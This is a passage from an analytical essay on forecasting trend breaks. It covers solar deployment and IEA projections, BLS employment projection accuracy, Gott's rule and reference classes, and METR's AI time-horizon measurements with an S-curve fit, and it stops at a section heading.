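They tested the experience curve on 51 products the way Farmer and Lafond had tested the time trend. The two methods were about equally accurate because cumulative production usually grows at a steady rate. If that rate is a constant r, the experience curve becomes a time trend with a drift of ω × r. The experience curve has an advantage only when production growth varies a lot, which makes ω easier to estimate. The hindcasts also favored the experience curve, since the researchers assumed that they knew future production.

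The experience curve and the time trend now give different forecasts for solar module costs, because growth in production is slowing. IRENA put total solar capacity at 2,393 GW at the end of 2025. If the world adds 560 GW a year, the total will reach about 5,200 GW by 2030, slightly more than one doubling. Module costs have fallen 20 to 25 percent per doubling, so the experience curve implies a fall of 22 to 28 percent by 2030, while the time trend implies 39 percent.

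A slowdown in deployment could therefore slow the fall in prices, but only if making more panels is what lowers their price. Lafond and colleagues point out that lower prices may also lead people to buy more panels. The next few years will test the two methods better than most of the historical record, in which they gave nearly the same forecasts.

### Flat projections

The IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* includes scenarios for each source of energy. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted the solar projections from successive editions against the solar capacity actually added. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy's rapid growth* (2017), he found that every outlook since 2002 had assumed the industry would hardly grow or would shrink. Each edition's projection started from the latest, higher figure and then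 stayed roughly flat.

| When the IEA published it | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2010 | 1–5 GW added in 2015 | About 50 GW |
| Early 2016 | 50 GW added in 2016, then levelling off | About 75 GW in 2016 and nearly 100 GW in 2017 |
| 2018 | Additions decline to 90 GW a year by 2035 | More than 600 GW in 2025 |
| 2021 | About 1,365 GW in total by 2025 | About 2,400 GW |
| 2022 | About 1,490 GW in total by 2025 | About 2,400 GW |

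The first row comes from *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article by Greenpeace's journalism unit, Unearthed. ScienceAlert reported the 2016 projection, and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported the 2018 one. The last two rows use the IEA's scenario for policies that governments had already adopted or announced, and take the 2025 figure from its path from 2020 to 2030. The 2021 edition projected a total of 2,550 GW for 2030, which the world passed in 2026.

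The agency's forecasts for renewable energy as a whole also levelled off. In its 2015 outlook it expected 144 GW of new renewable capacity a year through 2040, compared with 130 GW in 2014, as pv magazine's *IEA talks energy transition but still low balls future growth* (2015) reported. The world added 800 GW of renewable capacity in 2025.

Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* describes research showing that even Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy, underestimated solar. The IEA's forecasts on other subjects were much better. A review of all its outlooks from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine, found that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate.

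Extending the exponential trend was about as inaccurate as assuming that annual additions would level off. Farmer and Lafond noted in 2015 that solar energy had grown 42.5 percent a year for thirty years and would supply a fifth of the world's energy by 2027 if that continued. They presented this as a rough comparison and warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from a steady exponential trend. Growth at that rate would have multiplied solar output by 70 between 2013 and 2025, but output rose about 20-fold, to the 2,800 terawatt-hours reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), so the extrapolation was 3.5 times too high. A forecast that additions would stay at the 2013 level of about 40 GW a year would have put total capacity in 2025 at about 620 GW, nearly four times too low.

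### Scenarios and forecasts

The IEA says that these scenarios are not forecasts. According to Unearthed, it described the main one as an assessment of where current policy ambitions were likely to take the energy sector. PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar* reports that the agency's head, Fatih Birol, made the same point about the 2025 edition. One of that edition's four scenarios includes only policies already in force, another adds announced policies, and a third works backward from net-zero emissions in 2050.

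This reply is partly fair. A scenario with fixed policies can be useful to a government even if policies then change, and a conditional projection does not count as a call under the rules for scoring reversal calls. But many readers use the main scenario as a forecast, and the agency has said its current version gives a sense of the energy sector's "direction of travel."

Policy changes also don't explain the size of the errors. Unearthed points out that governments did not raise their solar ambitions tenfold between 2005 and 2010. Koomey, the researcher who measured computing efficiency, found two contradictions in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. If policy had caused the past growth, keeping the same policies should have kept solar growing. And if installers had added a steady 100 GW a year for two decades from 2018, total capacity would have grown about fivefold. By the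 experience curve, that would have made panels 40 to 50 percent cheaper, which should have raised sales.

Koomey suspected that the IEA's model capped the share of electricity from wind and sun because their output varies. He had found such caps in an American government model in the 1990s but could not confirm one in the IEA's. If he was right, the modelers had set a ceiling that was not based on solar's record. Grids do have trouble absorbing solar power, however, and this contributed to the decline in 2026.

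Some of the agency's projections improved later. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) reported a clear change in the 2019 outlook and suggested that Hoekstra's criticism had helped. But the 2021 and 2022 scenarios were still far too low. Even the agency's 2021 path to net-zero emissions implied about 1,900 GW by 2025, a fifth less than the world installed.

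### The fall in 2026

The IEA also publishes ordinary forecasts, which can be checked against actual installations. In October 2025 it predicted record additions of nearly 600 GW for that year and slightly lower additions from 2026 to 2028, according to pv magazine USA's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). S&P Global also expected a decline in 2026, the first in more than a decade, with Chinese additions falling from about 300 GW to 200, according to Kumar's *Global Solar Additions Set for First Decline in 2026*. In December 2025 BloombergNEF forecast a slight decline to 649 GW in 2026.

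Additions did fall, by more than most of them expected. The figures for 2026 are estimates, most of them made in November.

| Count | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 634 GW | 547 GW | −14% |
| BloombergNEF | 655 GW | 556 GW | −15% |
| SolarPower Europe (forecast from mid-2026) | 664 GW | 612 GW | −8% |

*Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) gives the IEA figures, and pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW 2025* gives those of the industry group SolarPower Europe. IRENA counts only 511 GW for 2025, largely because it measures the power that plants can feed into the grid, which is less than the rated power of their panels. The IEA's first count for 2025 was 605 GW, so the 2026 figures will probably change too, but revisions of that size would not turn a 14 percent drop into growth.

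The whole decline comes from China, where BloombergNEF expects additions to drop from 383 to 243 GW. Additions in the rest of the world are still growing. In June 2025 the Chinese government stopped guaranteeing prices for new solar plants and made developers compete in auctions. In provinces with a lot of solar power, midday electricity prices collapsed, and companies put off projects that would no longer earn enough. Many had also hurried to finish plants before the rules changed, which raised the 2025 total and lowered the 2026 one.

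S&P Global came closest on the size of the drop, expecting Chinese additions to fall by a third, while BloombergNEF's latest estimate is a fall of 37 percent. BloombergNEF cut its world forecast from 649 to 584 GW in October and to 556 GW in November. After nearly two decades in which most solar analysts forecast too little growth, Jenny Chase and colleagues at BloombergNEF wrote that the forecasts for 2026 had been "too optimistic."

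### A pause or a lasting break

Yearly additions have started to fall, at least for now. Total capacity is still growing, by more than a fifth in 2026, but its growth has slowed. If it followed an S-curve with an inflection point in 2025, it would level off at somewhat under 5,000 GW. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the IEA expects 3,600 GW more between 2026 and 2031. Even after allowing for the different ways of counting, that would take the total past the S-curve's ceiling with no sign of levelling off.

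Solar growth has paused before. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) cites the research company GlobalData, which counts the 2026 drop as the first since 2018. China also cut its solar subsidies in 2018, and additions that year were flat or slightly down, depending on the count. Growth resumed in 2019. The IEA published its projection of a long decline to 90 GW a year during the 2018 pause.

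The 2026 drop may be another pause, mainly because additions outside China are still growing. They rose 15 percent, from 272 GW in 2025 to about 313 GW in 2026. If that pace continued and China stayed at 243 GW, world additions would pass the 2025 record in 2028. But the drop could also be a lasting break, because its cause is spreading. Brazil and much of Europe now also have too much solar power at midday, so grid operators order some plants to shut down, and the others sell their power at low prices.

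Both the IEA and BloombergNEF expect annual additions to start growing again in 2027, but more slowly than before. The IEA forecasts 632 GW in 2030 and BloombergNEF 658 GW, each almost exactly its own figure for 2025. BloombergNEF has cut its 2030 forecast by more than 200 GW since the middle of 2025. Both forecasts imply no net growth over five years, much like the flat scenarios that proved wrong for so long. This time, however, additions have already fallen, and forecasters can identify what is holding back growth.

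Panel sales in Europe are one sign to watch. Distributors there are selling some modules for as little as €0.08 a watt to clear stock from cancelled or delayed projects. If low prices bring buyers back, the market is only pausing. If panels keep getting cheaper and additions still don't rise, panel prices no longer limit sales, and demand has probably reached the stage that demand for cotton cloth and steel reached before those industries started to lose jobs.

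Batteries matter for the same reason, because they let solar plants sell midday power in the evening. If battery capacity grows quickly in China, prices for midday power should recover, and the new auctions should draw more projects. Auction results would recover before the plants are built, so they would give an earlier signal than yearly additions.

Settling the question from additions alone will take longer. Over the past decade, their growth averaged about 30 percent a year, but growth in a single year typically differed from that average by about 25 percentage points. By the detection formula, a drop from 30 percent growth to none would take about three years to confirm, so the figures for 2028 should show it clearly. A drop to 10 percent growth would take about six years to confirm.

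## How often long trends turn, and which trends to compare with

While waiting for more yearly figures on solar power, a forecaster can check how often comparable trends have broken. Nobody keeps a single record of long trends, so the forecaster has to estimate base rates from separate collections, and the estimates differ.

The most thoroughly scored collection of projections covers American jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) regularly projects employment ten years ahead for every industry and occupation, and later grades most of these projections.

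### The bureau's grades for 2014–2024

The Bureau of Labor Statistics correctly projected whether employment would grow or decline in 86 percent of occupational groups, according to its *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, and in 11 of 16 major industry sectors (69 percent), according to its *Industry Projections Evaluation*. It expected manufacturing, information, utilities and the federal government to lose jobs, but all four gained them. It expected mining to grow slightly, but mining lost about 30 percent of its jobs.

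The bureau's 11 correct sector projections were all of growth. The four sectors it expected to shrink all grew, and the only one that shrank was one it expected to grow. Predicting growth everywhere would have been right for 15 of the 16 sectors, or 94 percent. Peirce's score, the measure used for the tornado forecasts, is −0.27 for the bureau's predictions of decline, worse than the zero a forecaster would get by predicting decline every time. The sample has only one actual decline, so that score could easily change in another decade. Among the 22 major occupational groups, 4 lost jobs and the bureau had projected declines in only 2, so it missed at least 2. Predicting growth for every group would have been right 82 percent of the time, almost as often as the bureau was.

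The bureau did better on the size of changes. BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* describes its naive forecast for industries as a straight line fitted to the previous ten years of employment and extended for another ten. In manufacturing, the naive forecast was off by 34.2 percent and the bureau's projection by 11.3 percent. The bureau was closer in 12 of the 16 sectors, with an average error of about 12 percent, compared with 20 percent for the naive forecast.

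But this straight line was easy to beat because it ran through the recession of 2007–2009, when factories and builders cut millions of jobs, and extended those losses into the future as a lasting trend. It predicted 8.4 million factory jobs for 2024, but there were 12.8 million. Assuming that factory employment would stay at its 2014 level, about 12.2 million, would have given an error of 5 percent, less than half the bureau's.

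In the decade before, extending the past trend in a straight line had predicted manufacturing jobs better than the bureau's model, according to BLS's *Industry Projections*. It did better because factory jobs fell steeply in the early 2000s and again in the 2007–2009 recession. Then the decline stopped, and extrapolation became three times worse than the model. Whether a model beats extrapolation therefore depends heavily on whether the trend broke during the test.

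For occupations, the naive forecast is that each one keeps its share of all jobs. BLS was closer for 475 detailed occupations, and the naive forecast was closer for 345. The errors in all the shares add up to 19.6 percentage points for BLS and 21.1 for the naive forecast, an improvement of 7 percent. In the 2012–2022 round, BLS reported an improvement of only 4 percent.

The share of forecasts that got the direction right was 78 percent for 2008–2018 (BLS), 77 percent for 2012–2022, and 86 percent in the latest figure. The Cleveland Fed's *Estimating Occupational Employment* (2026) attributes the latest increase to a new way of matching old occupation codes to new ones, so the increase is weak evidence that the forecasts have improved.

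### How many turns the bureau caught

Predicting directions is much easier than predicting turns. If 90 of 100 occupations keep their earlier direction and 10 turn, a forecaster who extends every trend gets 90 directions right but misses all 10 turns. Scoring turns also requires knowing which way each series was heading before the forecast. The bureau doesn't score its forecasts this way, but its straight lines show the earlier direction fairly well.

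In five sectors, employment moved in the opposite direction from a clear trend line. The figures are in millions of jobs, and those for 2014 are approximate.

| Sector | 2014 | Straight line for 2024 | Bureau's projection | Actual 2024 | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 6.1 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 8.2 | Caught |
| Financial activities | 8.0 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 9.2 | Caught |
| Manufacturing | 12.2 | 8.4 | 11.4 | 12.8 | Missed |
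| Information | 2.73 | 2.13 | 2.71 | 2.94 | Missed |
| Mining | 0.84 | 1.13 | 0.92 | 0.59 | Missed |

So the bureau predicted two of the five turns. It also predicted a turn for the federal government, where the trend had been slightly upward, but that turn didn't happen. Its projected decline in utilities, which had been nearly flat, was also wrong.

The two successes were recoveries from the housing and banking crash. The bureau assumes full employment in its forecast year, so after any deep recession its model predicts that hard-hit sectors will recover. That assumption is sensible, but it would not help anyone foresee a turn with another cause. The miss in manufacturing looks worse because manufacturing employment had already been growing since 2010. But 12.8 million factory jobs is still about a quarter below the 2000 level, so an analyst looking at forty years of data may see a long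 pause in a decline where one looking at twenty sees a reversal.

BLS has also misjudged individual occupations. It projected 385,000 more secretaries between 1988 and 2000, but their number fell by 59,000. BLS acknowledged the miss and attributed it to better office technology and to managers who had started doing their own routine office work. In 2010 it expected the number of telemarketers to grow 7 percent in a decade, but the number fell by almost half (Atalay 2020, *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*). BLS similarly forecast growth for bank tellers just before their number began a long decline.

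The Bureau of Labor Statistics did best at anticipating demographic change. In its projections for 2006, 2008 and 2010, it correctly anticipated that growth in women's labor force participation would slow and that the aging of the baby boom generation would affect the workforce. Aging is unusually easy to foresee, since everyone who would be 60 in 2010 was already alive in 1950. The bureau was years late in recognizing that the trend toward earlier retirement among older men had ended, which depended on their choices.

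### Does expertise beat extending the past?

Atalay, an economist at the Philadelphia Fed, compared the bureau's projections for about 100 occupations with how their shares of the workforce later changed. The projections explained 16 percent of the variation in growth in the 2000s and 26 percent from 2010 to 2019. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's index of how easily computers could automate each occupation, built early in the 2010s, explained 18.5 percent by itself. Together, the two explained about 34 percent.

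The index helped rank occupations but was a poor guide to which ones would disappear. In Atalay's combined equation, an occupation that was certain to be automated, and whose share the bureau expected to stay the same, would lose only about 7 percent of its share in nine years. He chose the equation's weights after seeing the outcomes, so the 34 percent overstates what a forecaster in 2010 could have achieved.

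Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, argues that the bureau usually gets the direction of change right but has underestimated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. For example, the number of data scientists grew 553 percent, while the bureau had projected 23 percent. He also considers the decline in retail sales jobs after 2014 a major miss.

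Atalay's results imply a similar factor. The spread of actual growth rates across occupations was 2.1 times the spread of projected rates in the 2010s and 2.3 times in the 2000s. But when the bureau projected that one occupation's share would grow 10 points faster than another's, it grew about 9 to 11 points faster on average, so the projections were about the right size given how little anyone knew. A forecaster who can't tell which occupation will boom should project modest growth for all the candidates, and will then understate growth in the one that does. Bolder projections would have come closer to the actual spread but had larger errors.

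Several reviews find that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) barely beats simple extrapolation. Rosenthal, a bureau official, wrote in *The quality of BLS projections* (1999) that the bureau had projected broad trends fairly accurately but had not improved over time. Stekler and Thomas, in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (2005), found its projections mostly about as accurate as naive extrapolation.

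In the longest test, the economist Maxim Massenkoff used a language model to turn eighty years of the bureau's written job outlooks into scores. According to The Indicator from Planet Money's *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), the outlooks predicted the direction correctly about 70 percent of the time. Over two decades, the third of occupations with the best outlooks grew 57 percent on average, and the third with the worst still grew 12 percent. Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss?* (2025) quotes his conclusion that the outlooks were "not that much better than a naive forecast" based on the previous decade's growth. He infers that jobs usually disappear over decades, not years.

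The Cleveland Fed's study seems to contradict him. It compared projections with actual growth for 647 occupations in 36 states from 2014 to 2024. Extending each occupation's recent trend predicted the right direction about 50 percent of the time, and the bureau's national projections did so about 60 percent of the time. The correlation with actual growth was 0.04 for past growth and 0.23 for the national projections. Both methods had large errors, averaging 28 percentage points for the bureau and 35 for the trend, when the average occupation grew 8 percent.

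The two results are compatible because the studies extended different trends. Massenkoff used ten years of national growth. The Cleveland Fed used state trends from 2009 to 2014, which mostly reflect the recovery from a deep recession because they are short and start in an unusual year. State employment estimates for a single occupation are also noisy. Extrapolation seems to work best when the old trend is long and the group is large.

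Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found that the mix of American jobs changed less between 1990 and 2017 than at any other time in nearly 150 years. Farm work, by comparison, fell from 40 percent of jobs at the start of the twentieth century to less than 2 percent now. Most of the modern grades come from this stable period, which probably makes extrapolation look safer than it would be in a more disruptive one.

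### When nobody knows the cause

For some trends there is no comparable record and no good theory of what drives them. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for such cases in 1993. If an observer comes across something at a random moment in its life, the fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose it is a years old. It will last more than t further years only if that fraction is below a/(a + t), so:

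chance of lasting t more years = a ÷ (a + t)

When t equals a, the chance is one half, so the median forecast is that the thing will continue for as long as it has already lasted. A version of this idea is called Lindy's law, after a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed how long shows would run.

Gott's own example was the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he visited in 1969. By his rule, it had an even chance of standing for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. The 95 percent range runs from 1/39 of the current age to 39 times the current age, which for the wall was about 11 weeks to 312 years.

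In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander applied the rule to AI in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He was answering people who say that every exponential trend must flatten, including researchers who had fitted a flattening curve to AI progress early that year. He argued that everyone agrees growth has to slow eventually, but that doesn't mean it will slow just when somebody is analyzing it. His example was countries with falling birth rates, where the United Nations kept projecting that the decline would ease while it continued.

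He illustrates the rule with two geysers. According to their signs, the first last erupted 100,000 years ago and the second ten minutes ago. For a visitor who knows nothing else, the rule puts the chance of an eruption in the next hour at about one in 900 million for the first geyser and 86 percent for the second.

He dates the current era of AI, in which developers improve models mainly by making them bigger, from 2019. At seven years old, the trend has a 7/9 chance of lasting two more years and a 22 percent chance of ending sooner. This estimate depends almost entirely on the start date.

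| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest | 14 | 13% |
| 2017, Alexander's earliest date | 9 | 18% |
| 2019, his main date | 7 | 22% |
| 2024, when several measures of AI ability began to rise faster | 2 | 50% |

Alexander's wording supports the last row. He says that the expected wait until a mysterious trend changes shape is the time since its last change. If AI progress sped up in 2024, the trend is two years old. He might reply that the speed-up was a small bend in a much older trend. That is reasonable, but then the estimate depends mostly on the analyst's judgment about what counts as a change.

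A more general formula avoids having to choose one date. Assume that breaks come at some constant yearly rate, and that the analyst has no idea beforehand whether the rate is closer to one a year or one a century. After seeing n breaks in A years:

chance of no break in the next t years = [A ÷ (A + t)]ⁿ

With one break at the start of the record, this becomes Gott's rule. If both 2019 and 2024 count as breaks, n is 2 and A is 7, and the chance of another within two years is 40 percent. For American productivity, with three breaks in the 79 years since 1947, the chance of another within ten years is 30 percent.

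All these figures cover breaks of any kind. Alexander's 22 percent includes the possibility that AI progress speeds up, so it is too high an estimate of the chance of a plateau.

### Objections to the rule

Gott's rule assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment. It fails for a wedding guest, who sees the marriage at its very start and would be wrong to give it an even chance of ending within an hour when it is an hour old. People usually look at a trend because it has just set a record or faltered, so their timing isn't random either. A trend that has recently faltered is more likely than usual to be near its end.

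Gott's rule also leaves out what is known about similar things. It gives a ten-year-old dog an even chance of reaching twenty, and the physicist Carlton Caves offered to bet against that for the oldest dogs on a list he had drawn up. The rule has the same problem with any trend that has a known lifespan or a nearby limit. Men's retirement ages had been falling for at least 75 years by 1975, so the rule would have given an 88 percent chance that the fall would continue for another ten. The fall stopped in 1985, and because a participation rate can't go below zero, it could not have fallen for another 75 years.

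Alexander accepts much of this. He presents the rule as a default for real ignorance and says a model of the process is better when one exists. For example, an epidemic's peak depends on how quickly the infection spreads and how many people can still catch it. Aircraft speed records came from three or four generations of engines, which each improved until they reached their limits. The last record stands at about 3,500 kilometers an hour because nobody has paid to develop anything better. An engineer could have foreseen the engine's limit, and an economist could have foreseen the lack of buyers.

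The rule is still useful as a warning against forecasting a break every year. By 2015 solar power had grown rapidly for about thirty years, so the rule gave a 3 percent chance of a break in the following year. The International Energy Agency, with its flat scenarios, in effect assumed a break in every edition.

### When age is evidence

Gott's rule predicts that older trends have longer left to run. Whether that is right depends on whether some trends are more durable than others. Two hypothetical sets of 1,000 trends, all starting at the same time, show why.

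In one collection of 1,000 trends, every trend has the same 10 percent chance of breaking each year. After 20 years, 122 are left. In the next ten years, 65 percent of these will break, the same proportion as in the first ten, because the survivors lasted by luck and their age doesn't help predict when they will break. Gott's rule gives 33 percent, which is far too low.

In the other collection, half the trends are fragile and break at 20 percent a year, and half are durable and break at 2 percent. Of the new trends, 54 percent break within ten years. After 20 years, about 340 are left, and all but about 6 of these are durable. Of these survivors, 20 percent break in the next ten years. Age is good evidence of durability here because nearly all the fragile trends have already broken.

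Real trends clearly vary in durability, so a trend that has already lasted a long time should be less likely to break soon. But nobody has measured how much durability varies. Physical limits have the opposite effect, since a trend approaching such a limit becomes more likely to break as it ages.

### Fast growth, recessions and sudden jumps

National economies are a reference class in which unusually fast growth does not last. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers found a correlation of only about 0.3 between a country's growth in one decade and its growth in the next. Growth per person averages about 2 percent a year. A country growing at 8 percent is 6 points above that average, so its expected growth in the next decade is 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.8 percent. They also found 28 episodes of growth above 6 percent a year. The median episode lasted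 nine years, and growth then typically fell to about 2 percent.

China was the exception, having grown that quickly for more than thirty years. Gott's rule gave its rapid growth an even chance of lasting another thirty, while the record of other fast-growing countries suggested that it would soon slow down a lot. Chinese growth fell from about 10 percent in 2010 to about 5 percent by the mid-2020s, so the other countries' record gave the better forecast, although 5 percent is still well above average.

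Recessions are a comparison class in which experts seldom predict the turn. In *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts?* (2001), Prakash Loungani, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, found that economists' average forecasts had predicted only two of 60 recessions around the world in the 1990s by the year before they happened. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Loungani studied 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Forecasters usually cut their growth forecasts before a recession year, but not by nearly enough until the year was almost over. Official and private forecasters did equally badly.

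Economists who never forecast a recession make the opposite error to the perpetual forecaster, because they are right in most years but miss every recession. An average of many forecasts is especially unlikely to predict a recession, because the few forecasts that do are outweighed by the rest. Economists' forecasts of growth are therefore weak evidence that no recession is coming.

*Discontinuous Progress in History* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, provides a base rate for sudden jumps in technology. It examined 37 trends, some of them centuries long, and found ten clear cases in which one advance was worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. These included the first nuclear weapons, which multiplied the energy in a given weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. Another 53 events were smaller or less certain. Large jumps do happen, but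 they are rare in any given year. The group sought out trends in which people suspected a jump, so jumps are probably less common in the typical technology. A series can also jump upward and then continue at its old rate, so a jump is not always a trend break.

### The reference-class problem

Every trend belongs to many classes, and forecasts based on different classes can contradict each other. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and the logician John Venn described it in the nineteenth century. American factory employment in 2014 is an example.

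| Comparison that a forecaster might have chosen in 2014 | Factory jobs in 2024 |
|---|---|
| The previous ten years, extended | 8.4 million |
| The four years of growth since 2010, extended | About 13.9 million |
| The bureau's projected growth for all jobs, 0.6 percent a year | About 12.9 million |
| Nothing changes | 12.2 million |
| Actual | 12.8 million |

The comparison with all jobs came closest, partly by luck, because total employment grew about twice as fast as the bureau expected. In 2014 a forecaster could have defended any of the four comparisons, because factory jobs were more than a quarter below their 2000 level but had been growing for four years.

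A narrow comparison class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples. American factory employment has only one history, while all industries in all countries would supply thousands of examples, most with little in common with American factories. A forecaster who picks a class after seeing the forecast it produces can get almost any answer, so it is better to choose the classes before calculating anything.

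### Which trends and forecasts survive to be counted

People notice a trend because it has lasted long enough to make a striking chart, so base rates calculated from the trends they notice tend to understate how often trends break. In the invented collection where every trend had a 10 percent chance of breaking each year, the 122 survivors had no breaks in 20 years. An analyst who studied only those charts would conclude that such trends almost never break. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of technology costs have a mild version of this bias, since they left out technologies that had not become cheaper.

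A base rate taken from famous reversals would be much too high. The trends in men's retirement, factory jobs and American oil are well known partly because they turned. A fair comparison group has to include trends that attracted little attention.

Some old forecasts are also missing or were never graded. The Cleveland Fed's study covers 36 states because some of the others had not kept their old projections, and its researchers had to recover those of 14 states from an internet archive. BLS did not grade its 2010–2020 projections because of the pandemic. It also left its 2014–2024 projections of the labor force and the wider economy ungraded, according to its *Projections Evaluations Homepage*. A shock such as a pandemic makes a decade hard to score fairly, but dropping such decades removes the years in which forecasts are likely to have done worst.

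People mostly remember dramatic forecasts. Atalay opens his article with the economist Irving Fisher, who said eight days before the 1929 crash that stocks had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau." Fewer people remember that in 1963 the bureau expected airline employment to grow more slowly because supersonic planes would let airlines carry more traffic without adding as many planes and workers. People also remember Gott's success with the Berlin Wall, but a list of everything someone applied his rule to in 1969, with the outcomes, would be much better evidence of how well the rule works.

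### A procedure for estimating the chance of a turn

A forecaster can start by writing down the series, the kind of break and the window of dates. The next step is to choose several reference classes, without looking at what they imply about the forecast, and calculate a base rate from each. The range of these rates is a better starting point than any single rate because it shows the uncertainty. Only then does the forecaster adjust for known causes.

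Suppose the question is whether trend growth in American labor productivity will change lastingly by 2036, in either direction. Three ways of using the record give these estimates:

| Basis | Chance of a break within ten years |
|---|---|
| Three breaks since 1947 | 30% |
| Gott's rule, from the slowdown of 2005 | 32% |
| Gott's rule, from a possible speed-up at the end of 2019 | 59% |

The estimates range from 30 to 59 percent. The highest assumes a break that the tests can't yet confirm, so it deserves less weight. Giving it a quarter of the total weight makes the average about 38 percent. Pritchett and Summers's finding that unusually fast growth tends to fade changes little here, because recent growth of 2.3 percent a year is close to the average since 1947.

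Known causes can then raise or lower the odds of a break. If a condition is twice as common before breaks as at other times, seeing it doubles the odds, which would raise a 38 percent chance to 55 percent. Much of the recent growth in productivity came from heavy investment, some of it in AI data centers, and investment booms usually end. AI could also make workers more productive as more companies adopt it. Both possibilities make a break somewhat more likely, but nobody has measured how often such conditions come before one. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 seems about right, and gives a chance of just under 50 percent.

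How far to adjust a forecast should depend on the type of cause. The Bureau of Labor Statistics was right to rely heavily on demography, because people already born will age at a known rate. Causes that depend on an invention, or on how quickly people adopt it, have been a much less reliable basis for forecasts, as with the supersonic plane. The bureau generally adjusts for new technology conservatively and only on convincing evidence. That caution made it late to forecast the turns in teller and telemarketer employment, but also kept the bureau from basing many forecasts on machines that never arrived.

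BLS's latest *Employment Projections* (2026) predicts that utilities employment will grow 9.8 percent by 2035, more than in any other sector, mostly because of rising demand for electricity, including from AI. It also predicts that factory jobs will rise 0.6 percent and federal jobs will fall 3.4 percent. Ten years earlier, the bureau had expected all three to shrink. The new utilities forecast has strong support, as long as demand for electricity keeps growing, because it rests on both a recent trend and a specific cause. The predicted rise in factory jobs is far smaller than the bureau's usual error, so it is weak evidence that they will rise rather than fall.

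## AI time horizons: a plateau called in early 2026

In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, and found that it had passed its inflection point eight months earlier. Scott Alexander was partly answering them when he applied Gott's rule to AI. The bend in their curve has a lot to do with how METR calculates the time horizon.

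### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's 228 tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the longest would take a person up to 30 hours. A program checks the answers. To measure how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to do it and averages the times of their successful attempts, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For the 29 percent of tasks without a reliable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate.

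Each AI model then tries every task several times. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the model has a one-half chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 should complete 80 percent of tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, 70 percent of 30-minute tasks, and 30 percent of 8-hour tasks.

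The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works, which is usually much less time than a person would need. The tasks are ones a newcomer to a project could do from written instructions, and METR warns that professionals who know their project well would do them faster.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, found that the time horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, or grew about 3.6-fold a year. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days (interval 107 to 161), or about 7-fold growth a year, and since 2024 it was 89 days.

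The 131-day doubling time depends partly on which tasks METR includes, much as a productivity trend can change when the data are revised. On the previous set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper.

### Two S-curves

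*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 models that had set records on METR's older task set, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, and models released around then had horizons of about 100 minutes. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so this fit implies that horizons would level off at roughly three and a half hours.

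They also proposed an explanation. Since September 2024, developers have trained "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Ge and colleagues treated reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying model:

horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

In the fitted model, base ability and reasoning ability each follow their own S-curve. The inflection point for base ability falls on 21 November 2024, and the one for reasoning falls on 6 June 2026, about four months after publication. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. On this account, gains from reasoning had hidden a plateau in the underlying models, and growth would continue only with another breakthrough of the same size.

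Staggered S-curves can add up to a long exponential, as they have in computer chips. But the paper's proof concerns a simpler formula than the one it fits, a plain product of S-curves without the "1 +". In that product, every component grows at full speed from the start, so the total growth rate can only fall as the components level off one by one. The fitted formula can reproduce the 2024 speedup in time horizon growth, because reasoning adds almost nothing until it takes off, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

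The S-curve for reasoning was also fitted to seven models released over 14 months, and its inflection point fell more than six months after the last of them. Hubbert avoided inferring a ceiling from such early data by using geologists' estimates.

### Why the fit bent early

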